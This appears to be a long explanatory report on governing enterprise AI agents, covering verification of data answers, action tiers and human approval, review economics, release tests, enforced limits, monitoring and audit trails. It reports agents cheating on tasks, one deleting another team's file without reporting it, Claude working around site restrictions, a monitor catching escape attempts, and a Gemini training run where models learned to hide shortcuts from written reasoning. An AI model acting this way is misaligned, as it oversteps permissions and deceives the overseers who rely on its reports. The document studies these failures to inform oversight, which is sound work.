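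Definitions also go out of date. If finance stops counting refunded orders in January and nobody updates the definition, every agent will give the same outdated figure, and their agreement will make it look reliable. Any metric built on that definition, such as revenue per active customer, will be outdated too. Technology heads at investment firms warn that companies may overlook this upkeep (Jones, 2026, *Buy-side firms warn semantic layers not a quick fix for AI integration*). In MIT CISR's 2024 survey, only 21% of executives rated their organization's data curation as well developed.

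### Reference questions

OpenAI tests its agent on questions about important metrics, each paired with a human-written query. Xu and colleagues explain that the test runs the agent's query and compares its SQL and result with the expected ones. A grading program then gives a score and an explanation, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. The tests run continuously, so OpenAI can see when a change to the agent has broken a previously correct answer.

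Comparing the SQL can expose a query that gets the right total by luck. Better test data also helps. Jin and colleagues added rows to the database for six of their questions so that a wrong query no longer gave the right result. In the shop's table, adding a second order from Chloe would leave the correct total at three, but the query with two mistakes would return four.

The reference queries may be wrong too. BIRD's creators had two people work independently on each query and an expert review the results, but errors remained. An AI reviewer can help find them. One built by Jin and colleagues runs its own test queries against the database. It found 138 of 161 errors that an earlier team of specialists had reported, plus others the team missed. About 83% of the examples it flagged in BIRD Mini-Dev contained errors, so a person still has to make the final decision.

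Reference questions also tend to be clearer than the ones managers ask. OpenAI's agent asks for clarification when a request is vague, but if nobody replies, it uses a default, such as a date range of the last seven or 30 days. A company could include some vague questions in its tests and give credit only if the agent asks what the user means or states the interpretation it chose.

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that the next answer is right, so a company might add an automated reviewer to check every answer. Sourati and colleagues tested one in a system that divided the work among several agents. The reviewer approved 87% of the strongest models' wrong answers. It could also be too strict. GPT-6 Astra working alone correctly answered a question comparing reports of identity theft and fraud, but with the reviewer it gave up after 41 calls because the reviewer rejected a table labeled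 "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud.

### Visible queries and certified tables

OpenAI's agent summarizes its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the query results. A manager who can't read SQL could still object to an assumption such as "I counted everyone who signed in". But the agent writes the summary itself, so it may describe the query the agent meant to run rather than the one it ran. Software could display the table, dates and filters directly from the query, though the manager would still need to know which table, dates and filters were right.

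A certified dataset is a table that the data team has checked and agreed to maintain. Certification helps when many tables look alike. One OpenAI employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out which table to use, because some include logged-out users and others don't. Bloomberg Media's agent uses a catalog of what the company knows about its data for a similar purpose, according to Google Cloud, which sells the catalog.

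Certifying a table doesn't ensure that the agent uses it correctly. In the shop example, all the totals, from two to five, came from the same table. Access rights can also change the answer. If an employee doesn't have access to a table, OpenAI's agent either tells them so or uses another dataset they can access. Two managers could therefore ask the same question and get different totals, so each answer should include its source.

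### Analyst sign-off

Figures for a board, a regulator or investors are worth having an analyst check. She should work out the number from the question before seeing the agent's query, because people easily accept an approach while reading the SQL for it. She can then compare the result with a figure the company already trusts. For example, the total value of the orders used to count active customers should match the sales in the accounts.

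This check catches a query that omits DISTINCT or drops the final day of data, but not a definition that both the analyst and the agent have misunderstood, so finance should confirm the definition separately. Sign-off also fails if a manager copies an unchecked number from a chat into a board presentation. The company could label every figure from the agent as unchecked until an analyst approves it, and require whoever assembles the board's papers to reject unapproved figures.

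### Answers that disclose too much

A correct answer can still reveal something the asker has no right to know. Agents often have access to more data than the people who use them. OpenAI avoids this by letting employees query only the tables they could already open. That protects a restricted payroll table, but not information that someone can work out from figures they are allowed to see.

Suppose a manager is allowed to see total bonuses for any group of at least ten people. She asks for the total in her region, where 12 people received $96,000, and then for the total among those of them who joined before September, which is $84,000 for 11 people. Both questions followed the rule, but subtracting one total from the other shows that the newest employee received $12,000. An agent could do this subtraction while explaining why bonuses rose, even if nobody was trying to learn a colleague's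 pay.

One remedy is to offer totals only for fixed groups, such as a whole region, so that nobody can define a group that leaves out one person. Another is to round the totals to the nearest $10,000. The two totals then become $100,000 and $80,000, and the manager learns only that the bonus was between $10,000 and $30,000, though she could narrow that range by asking about overlapping groups. The finance staff who pay the bonuses still need exact figures, which they should get under their own access rights.

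An agent's memory can also leak confidential information. OpenAI's agent can save a user's correction for that user alone or for everyone. If a personnel director explains that a team's costs will fall because the team is closing in March, and saves this for everyone, the agent could repeat it to the team. A refusal can also reveal a secret if it names a table called "March layoffs", so the agent should say only that it can't answer.

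## How do companies decide what an agent may do without a person?

Companies usually sort an agent's possible actions by the harm they could do. The agent takes the safest actions freely, software checks riskier ones, a person must approve the most serious, and a few are forbidden. Having a person check an action is worth the time only if a mistake would do a lot of harm and the person is likely to notice it.

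Most companies keep their agents on simple work. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a survey of 500 companies by HfS Research and Infosys, which sells IT services. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, respondents said that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. That figure is hard to believe if verifying means examining each decision, but respondents may also have counted a glance at a log.

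### Sorting actions into tiers

An action's tier depends on whether the company can undo it, how many customers or systems it can reach, and how sensitive it is. Sensitive actions include those involving money, private data or access rights. A shop might sort its agents' actions like this.

| Tier | Customer support | Software and operations | Analytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free action | Look up the customer's own order | Run tests in a sandbox | Query tables the asker may open |
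| Automated check | Refund up to $50 | Restart one server in a group | Share a sales chart within the team |
| Human approval | Refund more than $50 | Change the structure of a production database | Send figures to the board |
| Prohibition | Change where a past refund was paid | Delete backups | Show one employee's salary to another team |

The riskiest of an action's three properties should determine its tier, because averaging them can hide a serious risk. For example, a password reset is easy to reverse, but it could let a thief into the payment system. An email to every customer may contain nothing private, but nobody can recall it.

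The same tool can also belong in several tiers. Deleting a folder is harmless in a sandbox but could be disastrous on a live server, so the rules have to depend on the amount, the recipient, the system involved and what the agent has already done.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss this approach in the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a report with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments and universities. They note that IMDA's framework gives four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behavior by the agent, and limits set by the user. Companies can't assign unusual behavior to a tier in advance, because a routine action such as a $30 refund becomes unusual when it is the agent's fortieth in ten minutes.

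Commercial products offer more options than "allow" and "deny". According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. LangChain's software lets a reviewer approve, reject or edit an action. Editing is useful when a supervisor agrees with a refund but thinks the amount is wrong.

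*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers divide oversight between people and software. One is Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, built a program that sent each action his coding agent proposed to a small language model. The program approved the 90% of actions that were routine and posted sensitive ones to Slack, a workplace messaging service, for a person to review. Zhou stopped using it when Anthropic released auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. Nuro's engineers now forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that erase a folder and its contents. Zhou still checks the agent's reviews of pull requests before they go out.

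The other two companies set similar limits. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, checks every action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, and Vorwerck gives no evidence that their rules prevented harm.

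### When a person's review is worth the cost

Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong action costs L dollars, and a reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones. Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. With review, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the company also pays c for the reviewer's time. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c.

If one action in 1,000 is wrong (p = 0.001), each mistake costs $5,000 and each review costs $0.50, the reviewer has to catch at least 10% of mistakes (d = 0.10) for the company to break even. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands caught 13.6% of them overall. At that rate, a review would save $0.68 per action, $0.18 more than it costs. After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught about 5%, which would save only $0.25 per action, $0.25 less than the review costs.

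Rearranging the formula gives the smallest loss worth reviewing, c ÷ (p × d). The last row below assumes that an automated reviewer has already blocked 89% of the wrong actions, as Anthropic's did in the experiment, and that a person catches 5% of the rest.

| Who reviews the action | Average saving per human review | Smallest loss worth a human review |
|---|---|---|
| Person who catches 13.6% | $0.68 | About $3,700 |
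| Person who catches 5% | $0.25 | $10,000 |
| Automated reviewer, then a person who catches 5% of the rest | $0.03 | About $91,000 |

A company with a good automated reviewer should save human approval for actions that could do a lot of damage. Less damaging actions would also need approval if the agent made more mistakes or the human reviewer had time to read the requests.

The formula keeps d fixed, but d partly depends on how many actions the company sends for review. Adding a thousand harmless requests to a supervisor's queue costs $500 of her time and may also lower d by making her less likely to notice a harmful one. Reviewing a low-risk action can therefore lose money overall even if the review looks worthwhile on its own.

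Reviewers also block good actions. If a supervisor wrongly refuses 1% of refunds and each mistake costs $20 in complaints and extra work, the mistakes add about $0.20 per action, enough to cancel the $0.18 gain. Waiting for approval also costs money, especially during an outage.

The most serious problem with the formula is that it doesn't account for catastrophic losses. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying records worth $50 million. The average loss is $50 per action, so a reviewer who catches 13.6% of these mistakes saves an average of $6.80 per action and costs $0.50. Review is worthwhile by the formula, but the reviewer would still miss 86% of these mistakes, and a single one could bankrupt the company. Removing the agent's ability to perform the action would be better. The company also can't know that the chance is one in a million, because measuring it would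 take millions of similar actions.

The formula also leaves out accountability. A bank may want an employee to decide whether to close a customer's account, even if she nearly always agrees with the agent, because the customer can then ask her for reasons. That is a good argument for human approval, provided she has examined the case and could have decided otherwise.

### Letting an agent earn more freedom

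An agent's tier can change. Under the human-oversight principle in the Singapore Consensus, autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default", and companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Bengio and colleagues based their principles on company practice, research and government guidance, and acknowledge the evidence is stronger for some principles than for others.

Suppose a shop wants to raise the limit on refunds its agent can pay without approval from $50 to $100. For a trial period, a supervisor decides each refund between $50 and $100 before seeing what the agent would have done. If the agent makes no serious mistakes in n cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 ÷ n, a standard approximation. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without a serious mistake, or 50 weeks at 60 refunds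 a week, and the shop may well have switched to a newer model by then.

The rate at which a supervisor approves an agent's proposals is a poor measure of the agent's reliability, though it is quick to calculate. If she is tired and clicks "allow" every time, the agent gets a perfect record. The company might then stop requiring her approval on the basis of proposals she hadn't properly checked.

Even an accurate record of an agent's performance may not predict how well it does harder work. A support agent passes difficult cases to people, so its record consists mostly of easy ones. Suppose 95% of refund requests are easy and the agent gets 0.1% of them wrong, while the other 5% are hard and it gets 10% of them wrong. While people handle the hard cases, the agent's error rate is 0.1%. If the company lets it handle every request, the rate rises to about 0.6%.

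Researchers at Princeton University found that agents had become noticeably safer but little more consistent. This is another reason to expand an agent's freedom one kind of action at a time. A good record on damaged kettles might justify a higher limit for damaged toasters, but it is little evidence that the agent can handle a customer who burned her hand.

An agent's track record is also specific to the model it runs on. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. The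 test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An agent in a company's own systems may cheat more or less often than in these scenarios. But models differ widely in how often they cheat, even two Gemini 4 models. A company that replaces its agent's model should therefore go back to supervising the agent more closely until it has been retested.

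An agent's bad record on one kind of task probably predicts its behavior on other tasks better than a good record does. Cawley (2026) warns in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble where more is at stake. One serious mistake should be enough for a company to require human approval for an action again, even if the agent had to perform it correctly thousands of times before the company dropped that requirement.

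### Tests that an agent must pass before release

A company can also require tests that an agent, or a change it makes, must pass before going live. This is called a pre-release evaluation. When the evaluation serves as a release gate, it runs automatically and blocks any version that fails. For example, if someone rewrites the refund agent's instructions, the new version might have to match the old one's average score and pass every test of identity checks and refund limits. The company should set the pass marks in advance, because a team with a deadline will be tempted to lower them.

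Some companies let a change go live based on these tests alone. VentureBeat asked about this in an August 2026 survey of 140 readers and panel members who chose to take part. Plumb reports these answers from companies that deploy autonomous agents.

| Production changes without human review | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Already allow them for certain low-risk agents or changes | 32% |
| Are building toward them within a year | 24% |
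| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 42% |

In August, 56% of respondents said their companies let agents make changes without human review or planned to, compared with 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. More of the August respondents made the final decision on buying AI, but among them the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell, from 88% to 61%. Different people answered each month, so the surveys can't show that any particular company changed its mind. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found that in June about two-thirds of 157 companies allowed such changes or were building toward them, though that figure may include companies without autonomous agents.

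Companies have reason to be cautious about letting agents act without a person. Of the companies in the August survey that ran pre-release evaluations, 61% had seen an agent or other AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers in the past year. In the June survey, half had seen this happen, and only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. The most common complaint was that the tests didn't match real use.

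The 61% is the share of companies with at least one failure, so it doesn't measure how often tested agents fail. If each release that passed had a 5% chance of causing a visible failure, a company with 18 releases a year would have a 60% chance of at least one. A survey could therefore find a figure like VentureBeat's even if tests caught most problems. But a company can't assume that a version is safe because it passed.

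Tests become less useful if the agent always faces the same ones. The Princeton researchers recommend varying them by renaming data fields, changing the order of results and introducing faults. A test of the refund agent could make the payment tool time out after issuing a refund, to see whether the agent issues it again. The company should also turn each failure in real use into a new test, so that it at least doesn't release the same mistake twice.

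Respondents were still testing, and the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the July and August surveys. When VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most, 30% chose human review, 26% chose monitoring of live systems and 21% chose automated evaluation.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A tier works only if something keeps the agent within it. The PocketOS deletion showed that a written instruction may not be enough. An enforced limit uses separate software to block the action, whatever the model outputs.

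Instructions still help. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from a company that sells AI security, found that telling 22 models not to cheat on security exercises cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement for a few sentences of text, but a payment system that exceeded its limit 8.5% of the time would be unacceptable.

Enforced limits can have gaps too. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, and in some of them it worked around restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The cases come from Anthropic's own testing and use, so they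 don't show how often this happens at other companies. They suggest that an agent may respond to a restriction by finding another way to finish its task. Blocking one tool therefore protects less well than removing the access that all the tools depend on.

A company can cover every tool by sending all of an agent's requests through a gateway, a program between the agent and the company's systems. AWS sells a gateway that blocks every request by default once a company attaches a policy, which lists the requests to allow and under what conditions. For example, the gateway could allow a refund only if the order belongs to the customer in the conversation and the total refunded stays under $50. The gateway protects only the systems behind it, so an agent with a password to the payment system could bypass it.

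### Checking the rules with mathematics

A large company might need hundreds of such rules, and they may conflict or leave gaps. On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks the rules mathematically and then enforces them. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) explains in detail how it works.

1. The company describes its rules in plain language. Greenlight can also suggest rules based on the company's procedures, security standards and records of what the agent has done.
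2. A language model turns the rules into precise logical statements.
3. A program called a solver searches the possible orders in which the agent could use its tools, looking for any that would break a rule.
4. The company fixes the problems and approves the rules.
5. A gateway checks every tool request against the rules and blocks those that don't comply. The agent can't see or change the rules.

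For instance, a company might require a supervisor's approval before the total refunded on an order exceeds $50, but apply the limit only to individual payments. A solver could find that two $40 payments on the same order break the rule, even if nobody had thought to test that case. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Millward (2026) reports that the service also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. One such combination is permission to read customer records and permission to send email.

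AWS and Microsoft offered tools to enforce limits outside the agent before Greenlight, the analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS. He considers Greenlight an advance because it checks rules before they take effect and lets a rule depend on what has already happened during the task. AWS claims that companies will have to test each rule only once (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*).

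That claim needs qualifying, because a proof is only as good as the rules and assumptions behind it. Dickson points out that mathematics can show that a company's rules are consistent, but not that they are right. The analysis also depends on tools reporting accurately. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", Greenlight cannot detect the error. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, notes that a refund cap is easy to state precisely, but an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers is not. He also asks what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Greenlight blocks unapproved tools, but an agent can still use an approved tool in a way nobody foresaw.

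Rules also can't make an agent accurate. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for Greenlight by saying that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly, according to *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). That figure is about right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%) if one error ruins the whole job and the agent never corrects itself. But many of those errors, such as a $40 refund for a kettle that wasn't broken, would break no rule, so Greenlight would allow them.

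### Watching agents and stopping them

Some harmful actions will be within the rules, so companies also need to monitor agents while they work. But only about a quarter of the companies in VentureBeat's June survey ran real-time quality checks on live traffic.

Delays are harmful because an agent may compound its own mistake, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). If an agent changes 30 records a minute and an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond to an alert, the agent will have changed 450 records by then.

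Software should be able to stop an agent without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for the company's internal tests. It detects when a model tries to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A shop could use simple counts in the same way. Suppose its agent normally pays 60 refunds an hour, averaging $40, and the payment system pauses refunds when the count reaches 120 in an hour. If a fault makes the agent pay 600 an hour, the system pauses refunds after 12 minutes, when the agent has paid out $4,800. Without the limit, the agent would pay out $24,000 for every hour that nobody noticed. A product recall could also push refunds past 120, so the employee on call needs a way to raise the limit quickly.

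Shutting an agent down is often unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from an IBM framework, which first slows the agent's requests, then cuts it off from sensitive systems, and shuts it down only in critical cases. These controls must sit outside the agent so that it can't ignore or disable them. Sharda Tickoo of the security vendor TrendAI told Business Standard that the bigger challenge is containing the damage from a wrong decision, for example by using several specialized agents instead of one with full access. She and others regard a kill switch as a last resort.

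Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done, and companies need rollback or backups for that. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished, such as a refund that the agent has paid but not recorded, so the stop control should list every unfinished task and its last completed step. Companies can practice stopping an agent on a test system and measure the time from the first alert to the agent's last action.

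## Can an auditor establish what an agent did and who allowed it?

An auditor can usually establish what an agent did if a system outside the agent's control also recorded the action. Establishing who allowed it is harder, because a log may show that a supervisor clicked "allow" but not whether she read the request. Many companies lack the records to establish either. *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), an article from the market research firm IDC, reports that most enterprises can't verify what their agents do, though more than a third already have agents in finance and accounting.

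An auditor may want to know what happened in one case, such as a refund that a customer disputes, or whether a control worked all year, such as the rule that a supervisor must approve refunds above $50. These questions need different evidence. With a complete record of one refund, she learns almost nothing about the 700,000 others that year. If she instead checks a sample of refunds and finds no violations, she still can't settle a dispute about a refund that wasn't in it.

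### What an audit trail must hold

An auditor needs every field in the table below to reconstruct one case. The fields come from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) and *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), which is guidance from COSO, the committee whose control framework many companies follow.

| What to record | What the auditor can learn from it |
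|---|---|
| The agent, its model and their versions | Which program acted, and whether the company had tested it |
| The instruction or customer request | What the agent was supposed to do |
| The data and documents it read | What information it had |
| Each action, with details such as amount and recipient | What it tried to do |
| The result of each action | What actually happened |
| The identity it used, and the person it acted for | Whose access made the action possible |
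| The rule or person that allowed the action | Whether the company had authorized it |
| Later changes to the instructions or model | Whether today's agent is still the same one |

Logs can omit details of an action that an auditor needs. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent identities requires logs to include the requested action, but not parameters such as an email's recipient. An auditor who finds only "sent email" in the log can't tell whether a customer's data went to that customer or to a stranger.

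If an agent uses an employee's login, the audit trail also has to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that identify both the person and the agent.

When agents pass work to one another, each record should include the ID of the agent that assigned the task and a reference number for the whole job, as in the log format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). PwC, which sells advice on such controls, says in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* that otherwise each platform records its own part and no system holds the full sequence. Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for joining the records to whoever runs the coordinating software.

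### A refund with one missing field

In September, an internal auditor examines this log of a refund from March 4.

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:02 | Request | Customer asks for her money back for a broken kettle |
| 10:41:05 | Data read | Order 7719: one kettle, $80, delivered February 12 |
| 10:41:07 | Document read | Returns policy (version not recorded) |
| 10:41:52 | Approval | Supervisor allows an $80 refund on order 7719 |
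| 10:41:53 | Action | Refund agent 3.2, using its own account, requests the refund |
| 10:41:55 | Result | Payment system pays $80 |

At 10:30 that morning, the shop had shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14. The kettle had arrived 20 days earlier, so the refund broke the new rule. The auditor can't tell why, because the log, though it looks thorough, doesn't include the version number of the policy the agent read. If the agent read the new policy, it ignored a rule and may have done so for other customers. If it read a stored copy of the old policy, it followed the rule it had, and the shop needs to fix how it updates documents.

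### Who wrote the record

An agent's own log is weak evidence that it records everything the agent did. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the claim testable, Zhao narrows it to say that a person approved the recipient and the file before the agent sent each external email with an attachment in March. The auditor compares the agent's log with the logs of the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway that every external email passes through.

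| Email | What the auditor finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the records agree, and a user approved this recipient and file in advance | The email met the rule |
| 2 | The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the permission server's complete log holds no permission | The email broke the rule |
| 3 | The agent's log lists no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
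| 4 | The gateway delivered the email, but the agent's log doesn't include it | Undecidable, because a person using the same account may have sent it |

The second email alone disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the auditor would need evidence that she had seen every email and that each one had a permission. When the records can't show whether an email was permitted, Zhao advises reporting which record would have settled the matter and treating the lost log as a separate failure. A permission missing from the surviving records is not enough reason to report a breach.

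Companies often protect a log with a digital signature and a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. Editing an old entry breaks the chain. But a chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain on a log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

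For refunds, the outside record could be the payment system's, which the auditor should compare with the agent's log in both directions. A payment missing from the log suggests that the log is incomplete, and a logged refund with no payment suggests that the refund failed or the entry is false. The auditor would still miss compensation the agent gave in another form, such as store credit.

### What a recorded approval proves

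The second email in Zhao's example shows that a click may not authorize an action. The firm's rule required permission for a particular recipient and file, and the chat window couldn't issue it. In the kettle case, the approval was for $80 on order 7719, so the auditor can connect it to the payment.

The log can show an auditor that someone using the supervisor's account allowed the refund, but not who that person was. It can also show how long the approval took. If the supervisor approved 40 refunds in two minutes, she had three seconds for each, which isn't enough to compare a photograph with the returns policy. A longer gap doesn't prove that she read the request, because she may have been on the phone.

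The approver's refusals and corrections are better evidence, as are her responses to wrong requests that the company plants to test her. The company should also save what the approval prompt displayed, since she can't have judged a photograph it didn't show her.

### Why a rerun may not give the same answer

An auditor can't reliably fill a gap in a log by giving the agent the same request again, because the agent may act differently even if nobody has changed it. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different action. By the time of the audit, the vendor may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and the records the agent reads will have changed. If it issued a refund, for example, the order will now show that the customer has been repaid.

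A rerun on live systems could also pay the customer twice. It is safer to replay the session many times with stored copies of what the agent read. COSO's list of records to keep is useful for this: prompts, inputs, outputs, sources and the version of each setting. If the agent issues the refund in 97 of 100 replays, it has probably made the same mistake with other customers. If it issues the refund in only three, the mistake was probably a rare error. Replays help the auditor judge how widespread a problem is, but they can't prove what the agent did on March 4.

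### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers log this reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. An auditor can use the log to decide where to look, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the reasoning may leave out what influenced the action.

Google found a clear example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well on a task without doing what it was meant to test, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts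 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

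One small run can't show how often a refund agent hides its reasons, but a company that buys a model seldom knows how the vendor trained it. The model in Google's run still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so an auditor shouldn't ignore written reasoning, though she should give an admission more weight than a justification. If the agent wrote that the kettle looked undamaged but a refund would close the ticket faster, she has good reason to investigate. If it wrote a paragraph about the returns policy, that is much weaker evidence that it followed the policy.

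### Testing a control with a sample

To find out whether a control worked all year, auditors usually draw a random sample and test each item. If a share r of actions break a rule, the chance that a random sample of n actions contains no breach is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a breach rate of 1% and a sample of 25, that chance is 0.99²⁵, or 78%, so most such audits would find no fault with the control.

| Share of actions that break the rule | Chance that a sample of 25 shows no breach | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a breach |
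|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

If all 25 sampled refunds are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of the year's refunds broke the rule.

The sample an auditor needs hardly grows with the number of refunds, so 299 refunds are enough whether the company paid 100,000 or 10 million. But the same breach rate does more harm at higher volume. A clerk who handles 40 refunds a day and gets 1% wrong makes about two mistakes a week, while agents that handle 2,000 a day make 140.

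Agents also change during the year. Auditors can often test an ordinary automated control just once or twice, because the software does the same thing until somebody changes it. COSO warns that generative AI is probabilistic and that its models, prompts and data can change frequently, so one correct result is much weaker evidence. Suppose a new version of the refund agent skipped the identity check for three days in May, until an engineer replaced it. Those days account for less than 1% of the year's refunds, and a random sample of 25 has an 81% chance of missing them. An auditor who tested 25 refunds from each version would find the fault, but she would need a record of when each version ran.

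### Checking every record

Because the records are electronic, software can test every refund soon after the agent pays it. This practice, called continuous auditing, avoids the risk that a sample will miss a breach, but it finds only the breaches that the test can recognize. A program can flag every payment above $50 that has no approval. It will miss a refund split into smaller payments unless someone has programmed it to add them up, and comparing amounts can't show that a kettle refunded as broken actually worked.

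An AI model could judge cases like the unbroken kettle, though less reliably. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) notes that AI tests can cover all of a company's transactions but may be less conclusive about each one than traditional testing. Suppose 1% of 730,000 refunds are wrong, and an automated grader catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 4% of the good refunds. It would flag about 35,000 refunds, of which only about one in six would be wrong, and miss 1,460 errors. A company could reasonably use software to test every refund against exact rules and have people examine a random sample for errors of judgment.

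AI can also influence the auditors who use it. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people try to provoke failures in a shopping agent, with and without AI help. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with help, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Several of the researchers work at eBay. The participants were testing the agent for harmful answers rather than reading its logs, but an auditor with thousands of flagged refunds would also be tempted to accept the AI's verdict. The four practitioners interviewed for the study wanted findings they could reproduce and thought the auditing agents needed evaluation too.

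### When one agent drafts and another approves

Suppose one agent prepares a payment for an invoice and another approves it. KPMG, which sells audits and advice, warns in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) that such arrangements can undermine segregation of duties by merging roles that companies used to keep apart, especially if the agents share a model.

The FRC is more positive about having one model review another's work, since models differ in abilities and biases. It also considers it worthwhile to have the same model do the review with different instructions and priorities.

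KPMG and the FRC can both be right, because a reviewing agent catches careless slips better than misunderstandings it shares with the drafting agent. Suppose the drafting agent gets 2% of invoices wrong. A reviewer that catches 90% of those errors would leave 0.2% of invoices wrong. If half of the errors come from a misreading both agents share, the reviewer would miss all of those and catch 90% of the rest, leaving 1.1% of invoices wrong.

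Dividing the work between two agents also gives no protection against a dishonest engineer who can edit the instructions of both. He could tell the drafting agent to accept invoices from a company he owns, and the approving agent to pass them. COSO advises companies to separate the ability to configure AI from the authority to approve or review its output. The auditor should therefore identify who can change each agent and check that no one person can change both.

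PwC recommends looking at the combined actions of all the agents in a transaction. For example, having one agent add new suppliers and another pay them seems acceptable, unless a third agent can direct both.

Records of automated approval also need more detail than the word "verified". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends recording who or what did the checking, what evidence the checker used, and how independent the checker was of the agent that acted.

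### What auditors now ask for

Most guidance so far applies existing audit principles to AI. COSO's publication is guidance on using its framework, and KPMG (2026) distinguishes it from the framework itself, which sets authoritative expectations. Its most useful idea for financial reporting is a test of whether management relies on the AI. If software matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them based only on the software's output, management is relying on the AI. The company then needs to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its sample, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an employee repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

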